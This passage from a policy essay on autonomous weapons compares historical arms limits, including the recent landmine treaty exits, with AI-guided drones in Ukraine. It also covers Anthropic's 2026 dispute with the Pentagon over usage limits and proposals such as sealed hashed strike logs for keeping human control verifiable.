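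The less flattering reading is that states agreed only once the text no longer required anything. Morales (2026) takes this view in the headline *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("Killer robots without red lines"). Türkiye's statement before the adoption is better evidence for it. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, that "control" and "human judgement" set no standard beyond existing IHL, and that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Russia said after the adoption that each state should choose its own forms of control. A government could agree to the whole report on those terms without changing any weapon or manual.

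Both readings are partly right, because they concern different parts of the problem. States have converged on what a person must consider before launching a weapon. They remain divided over whether that person must be able to do anything afterwards. Most of the disputed clauses dealt with this second question, including the capacity to act on a judgement, the number of attacks and changes to the mission. The disagreement is narrower than twelve years of argument over "meaningful human control" might suggest, but it is substantive, and changing the adjective will not resolve it.

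The deleted ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects is one test of how far the agreement goes. The United States did not defend such weapons, but said that another paragraph already covered them. It could confirm this by publishing that interpretation, or by accepting the clause in the next draft with a note that the clause adds nothing to existing law. Refusing to do either would suggest that the clause was not redundant.

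## Whether limits on weapons survive military advantage

Sceptics doubt that armies would keep to any text agreed in Geneva. They argue that if a machine can choose a target in a tenth of a second and a person needs ten seconds, an army that waits for the person will lose to one that doesn't, so eventually no army will wait. States have tried to restrain useful weapons before, and the results are mixed enough that both sceptics and campaigners can cite examples.

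### Six earlier limits

In 1863 Russian engineers developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, for blowing up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded inside people. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet or face it, so it invited other states to St Petersburg, where in 1868 they agreed not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The weight limit did not last. In 1916 British pilots fired explosive bullets at German airships, and fighter planes later carried small explosive shells as standard. But apart from some use on the eastern front in the Second World War, armies have generally not fired exploding bullets at soldiers, and the ICRC regards the ban on doing so as customary law. Armies gave up very little military advantage by not using them, because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of the fight.

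States also gave up little in 1995, when they adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such lasers widely, and they worked only in a straight line and in clear air. The United States cancelled one laser programme that autumn. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

The limits on bombers and submarines would have meant giving up much more military advantage. In 1923 jurists from six countries drafted rules that forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and confined air attacks to military objectives. No government ratified them. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany told President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians, and that same month German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily. Two years later a British study found that only a third of the crews who thought they had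 attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The British chose to bomb whole cities rather than stop bombing Germany at night. In March 1945 an American raid on Tokyo killed perhaps 100,000 people in one night.

The submarine rule of 1936 required a submarine to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Nearly fifty states accepted the rule, including Germany. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its concealment, its main advantage, and it has no room for passengers. On the first day of Britain's war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. Germany removed its remaining restrictions in stages. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg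 found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the rule but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the British and Americans had done much the same.

Poison gas was militarily useful, but states mostly stopped using it. German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and by 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. Italy still used gas in Ethiopia, Japan in China and Iraq against Iran. But the main armies in Europe did not use it against each other in the Second World War, though both sides had large stocks. A 1993 convention also banned possession and set up a body to carry out inspections. Syria's government used sarin and chlorine against its own people in the 2010s.

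### Who has left the landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty bans using, making, storing and transferring anti-personnel mines. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but Russia's western neighbours did. Delval and Rogers (2026) recount in *Legality and Reality* that Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia acceded over the next two years, and Finland and Poland joined in 2012.

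Five European states have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports that the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025, citing greater threats to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. The exits of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, according to ReliefWeb.

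In *Eastern Europe, Divided by a Mine Wall*, Ivanova (2026) counts six states that have left the Mine Ban Treaty, probably including Ukraine. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, though its text does not provide for suspension. No other state seems to have left by late November 2026. About 160 remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia but decided to stay.

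The five countries leaving the landmine ban treaty intend to use their new freedom. In July 2025, Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported that Finland and Lithuania were set to start producing mines in 2026, and Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* describes plans to train Finnish conscripts to use them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and lists new use, production and acquisition among the causes. Mines from the five countries cannot explain that total, because none of them had left the treaty before the last week of the year.

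### Why some limits held

Five features help to explain these outcomes. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Limit | Military value of breaking it | Line | Could others see a breach? | Did rivals accept it? | Stigma | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Low against people | Clear | Often, from wounds | Yes | Moderate | Mostly held against people |
| Bombing of cities, 1923 | High | Vague | Yes | Not for long | Weak | Failed |
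| Poison gas, 1925 | Moderate | Clear | Usually | Yes, under threat of retaliation | Strong | Mostly held |
| Submarine attacks, 1936 | High | Clear | Yes, if anyone survived | Not for long | Weak | Failed |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Fairly clear | Probably, from injuries | Yes | Strong | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Moderate | Clear | Yes | Not Russia | Strong in most regions | Held for most members |

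The military value of the weapon best fits the pattern of which limits held and which failed. A clear line and visible breaches were not enough to preserve the submarine rule, because obeying it would have made submarines nearly useless against merchant ships. But six cases are too few to separate the causes. In both failures the weapon was valuable and the enemy had also stopped complying, so either factor could have been decisive.

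The Canadian political scientist Richard Price argues that military value does not fully explain the taboo on gas. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he points out that armies have adopted many weapons at least as cruel, and that defences such as masks did not make gas useless. He traces the taboo partly to historical accidents. In 1899, before anyone had a practical gas shell, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases, and from then on people discussed gas separately from other weapons. Germany argued in 1915 that it had not broken the ban because its chlorine came from cylinders, not projectiles. After the First World War, chemical companies seeking government protection exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which increased public fear of it.

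Price also thinks the taboo lowered the military value of gas. Officers who expected never to use it did not plan or train for it, so in 1939 their armies were badly prepared to fight with it and had another reason not to start using it. If Price is right, a rule adopted early can affect how large a weapon's military advantage becomes, because armies invest less in weapons they do not expect to use. The sceptics, by contrast, assume the advantage already exists when armies decide whether to give it up.

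Fear of retaliation, the main rival explanation to the taboo, probably accounts for much of the restraint in Europe. Italy used gas on Ethiopians and Japan used it on Chinese troops, neither of whom could respond in kind. But the taboo helps explain why governments that used gas so often denied it.

### How human control compares

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), by the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, warns campaigners against copying their earlier successes against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Those weapons were particular objects with limited military value, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and armies expect a great deal from it. Mines had also injured thousands of people whom campaigners could introduce to diplomats, while the harm from autonomous weapons was still mostly a prediction. Rosert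 and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to demand human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

The military value of removing human control varies widely. A ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, so if a rule required someone to approve each shot, militaries would abandon it at once, like the submarine rule. Checking a warehouse before bombing it usually takes minutes or hours that the attacker can spare. Militaries would probably break a single rule for all weapons when defending against missiles, which might discredit it for other weapons too. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is narrower, but it may still require armies to give up a significant advantage. Infantry are among the most common targets of small drones, and an army might gain a lot if its drones could hunt soldiers without a radio link.

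The line can be clear if it concerns the type of target, as in the ICRC's proposal, and not whether someone's control was meaningful.

Detecting violations is a harder problem. Gas leaves symptoms and a mine leaves a recognisable crater, but a drone that attacked on a pilot's command leaves the same wreckage as one that chose its own target. Both may be the same model with a different software setting. The enemy may never learn which it was, and neither may outsiders, as with the drones reported in Libya in 2020.

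Reciprocal restraint depends on each side being able to tell whether the other is complying. In 1940 Britain and Germany could each be confident that the other had not used gas, because an attack would have been obvious within hours. Suppose two armies would each keep requiring human approval for their AI weapons as long as the other did, but neither can see the other's settings. Each knows that the other could drop the requirement overnight, and that the last army to drop it would suffer. Both may then drop it, even though both would have preferred to keep it. The sceptics' argument is strongest in this case, and it doesn't assume that either army is ruthless.

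Stigma could make up for some of this, since people sometimes hold back even when nobody would catch them. But the survey experiments suggest that many people object less once they believe a machine makes fewer mistakes.

### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

In the war in Ukraine, keeping a person in control of a drone can mean missing the target. Small attack drones need a radio link to their pilots, and both armies jam it. The signal is often weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the jammer. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot describes a strike at 20 kilometres on what looked like a Russian tank and says that without AI guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

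The first attempts often went wrong. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. For a time both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Nobody can jam a cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Human control lasted where engineers found another way to get around jamming. But a cable limits a drone's range to some tens of kilometres, and it can snag or break.

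AI guidance has since become routine. The newsletter Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. Its role is usually fairly modest. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes an anti-aircraft drone that its makers have equipped with such guidance since March 2026. The system highlights a target up to two kilometres away, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button, and the drone flies to it alone. Covering two kilometres takes about half a minute at 250 kilometres an hour, and the operator can still adjust the thrust or blow the drone up during the flight. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls this "task-level autonomy" and says the country does not yet have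 fully independent killer robots. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also found that the systems typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves.

Longer-range weapons may have more autonomy. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) quotes Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that its long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control near the target, where software searches the live video for military equipment. Janes (2026) describes the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres, as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. A defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most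 of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

That claim comes from one unnamed source, and "AI targeting" could mean that software picked a vehicle or only that it stayed locked on to one a person had picked. So in 2026 Ukrainian forces clearly use many drones that finish an attack a person has started, and they have at least one widely used weapon that could probably start one too. How often anyone lets it do so is not public.

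Letting a drone finish an attack on its own is easy to defend when the target is another drone, since nobody is on board and little can change in half a minute. Attacking a truck on a road is different because the truck may pass a bus before the drone hits it. Going from finishing attacks to starting them is a small technical step. A drone that can find its tank again after losing sight of it in smoke already has much of the software it would need to find a different tank. Ukraine may therefore be repeating the history of air defence, in which a series of sensible fixes reduced the human role.

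### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American dispute of 2026 was about whether a supplier may set such a limit. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its language model, Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would either invoke an emergency production law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for cases in which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

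Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because he thought the technology was too unreliable, not because he thought such weapons wrong in themselves. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to help make them more reliable and added that the weapons would need proper oversight, because they could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional soldiers do. His position is therefore closer to Arkin's than to the Pope's. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports the same attitude across the industry, with companies describing the weapons as not ready yet.

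The department argued that law and military policy already covered both restrictions, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Hegseth objected to the principle, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception.

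The department's objection has some force, because voters can remove a government whose army fights badly but not a company's executives. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits, and the department could refuse those limits by buying from another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

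The California court ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law, but that the department could still choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge under the other law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's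 Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the exclusion upheld in Washington stands. The department had planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, according to a government lawyer cited in Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

Neither court decided whether a machine may choose whom to kill, but the case shows how little a supplier can do alone. Canadian Lawyer reports that OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, so the department had replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of the company's main safety principles, but Transformer notes that outsiders cannot tell what that requires without the full contract. The California court found that even while Anthropic's restriction was in force, the company could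 not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limit.

### Ways to make a norm last

Sealed records could solve part of the visibility problem. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a version of this approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013).

1. For each attack, the control station records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and when.
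2. Software computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. The army keeps the record secret and deposits only the hash with an international inspectorate.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the army shows the inspectors that one record. They compute the hash again and check that it matches.

An army could prove its case without revealing anything about its other attacks, and could not rewrite the record after a scandal. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since it was hashed, but the record may have been false from the start. The hash also doesn't reveal attacks that the army never logged. Inspectors would need to compare the number of logs with the number of strikes on the ground, and armies would have to let them. A drone that loses its link can't report what it did afterwards, though the station could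 record the target, area and software version before launch.

Limits on targets would be easier to check than limits on control. If an army promised that its autonomous weapons would attack only tanks, radars and ships, the enemy could search captured ones for software that recognises people. Encryption might prevent this, and the army could quickly load different software. Still, if a weapon repeatedly attacked soldiers while its radio was dead, that would be fairly good evidence of a breach. States would also have to revise their lists of permitted targets as weapons change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises existing approaches to governing autonomous weapons because they are typically fixed sets of rules.

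Exporters have leverage because modern weapons depend on software updates. A government could license a loitering munition for export only if the manufacturer removed the mode that attacks without approval and the buyer kept sealed logs. It could withhold updates from a buyer that broke the terms. This would work best for expensive weapons with few makers. It would do little about small drones that workshops assemble from commercial parts. A buyer that disliked the conditions could also go to another country, much as the Pentagon could go to another AI company, so exporters would have to act together.

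Willing states could also write a treaty outside the CCW. Canada began such an effort in October 1996, when it invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. The resulting treaty had clear rules because no opponent could veto them. It also influenced some states that did not join. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although it later supplied them to Ukraine.

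A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably lack Russia, the United States, Israel and perhaps China, and it might also lack Ukraine and its neighbours. It could still bind many future buyers and give banks and engineers a reason to avoid the worst weapons. But its members would be relying on stigma to restrain non-members, and they could seldom see when non-members broke its rules. This was less of a problem with mines. The exits from the mine ban in 2025 and 2026 suggest that members who live next to a hostile non-member are the most likely to leave. A new treaty could copy the mine ban's rule against leaving during a war, though Ukraine's "suspension" shows that a state in danger may find a way to avoid such a rule.

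### Norms that armies sometimes break

Defenders of a norm can reply that it can be worth having even if armies sometimes break it. The test is whether armies use the weapon less often than they would if nobody objected. Chemical attacks in Syria killed well over a thousand people, but most wars since 1945 have involved no gas. The mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) records that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, while the five governments were leaving the treaty. In its statement on the exits, MAG asked those governments to keep to the treaty's norms anyway, which would make little sense if a norm ended with a legal obligation.

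The reply is sound, but it depends on how a state behaves when it breaks the rule. Syria denied using gas, and by denying it conceded that using it would have been wrong. Finland and the Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, waited six months and argued openly that mines were justified next to Russia. That was more honest and more lawful, but it may do the norm more damage, because it turns a ban for everyone into a ban for countries with peaceful neighbours. The equivalent for human control would be a government that stopped insisting a person had approved each strike and said that no approval is needed when communications are jammed.

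Whether an exception to human control stays an exception also depends on what an army does when the pressure eases. A drone unit that lets software finish an attack only when the pilot's link fails still treats human control as the standard, but one that leaves the software in charge on a quiet day with a perfect signal has adopted a different standard. A unit's manuals and settings would show which standard it follows, if the army published them.

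Armies that have adopted autonomous weapons may find them harder to give up than chemical weapons. After the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors watched governments burn or neutralise their declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. Software that searches for targets has no physical stockpile for inspectors to watch being destroyed, and an army that deleted it could restore a copy in minutes.
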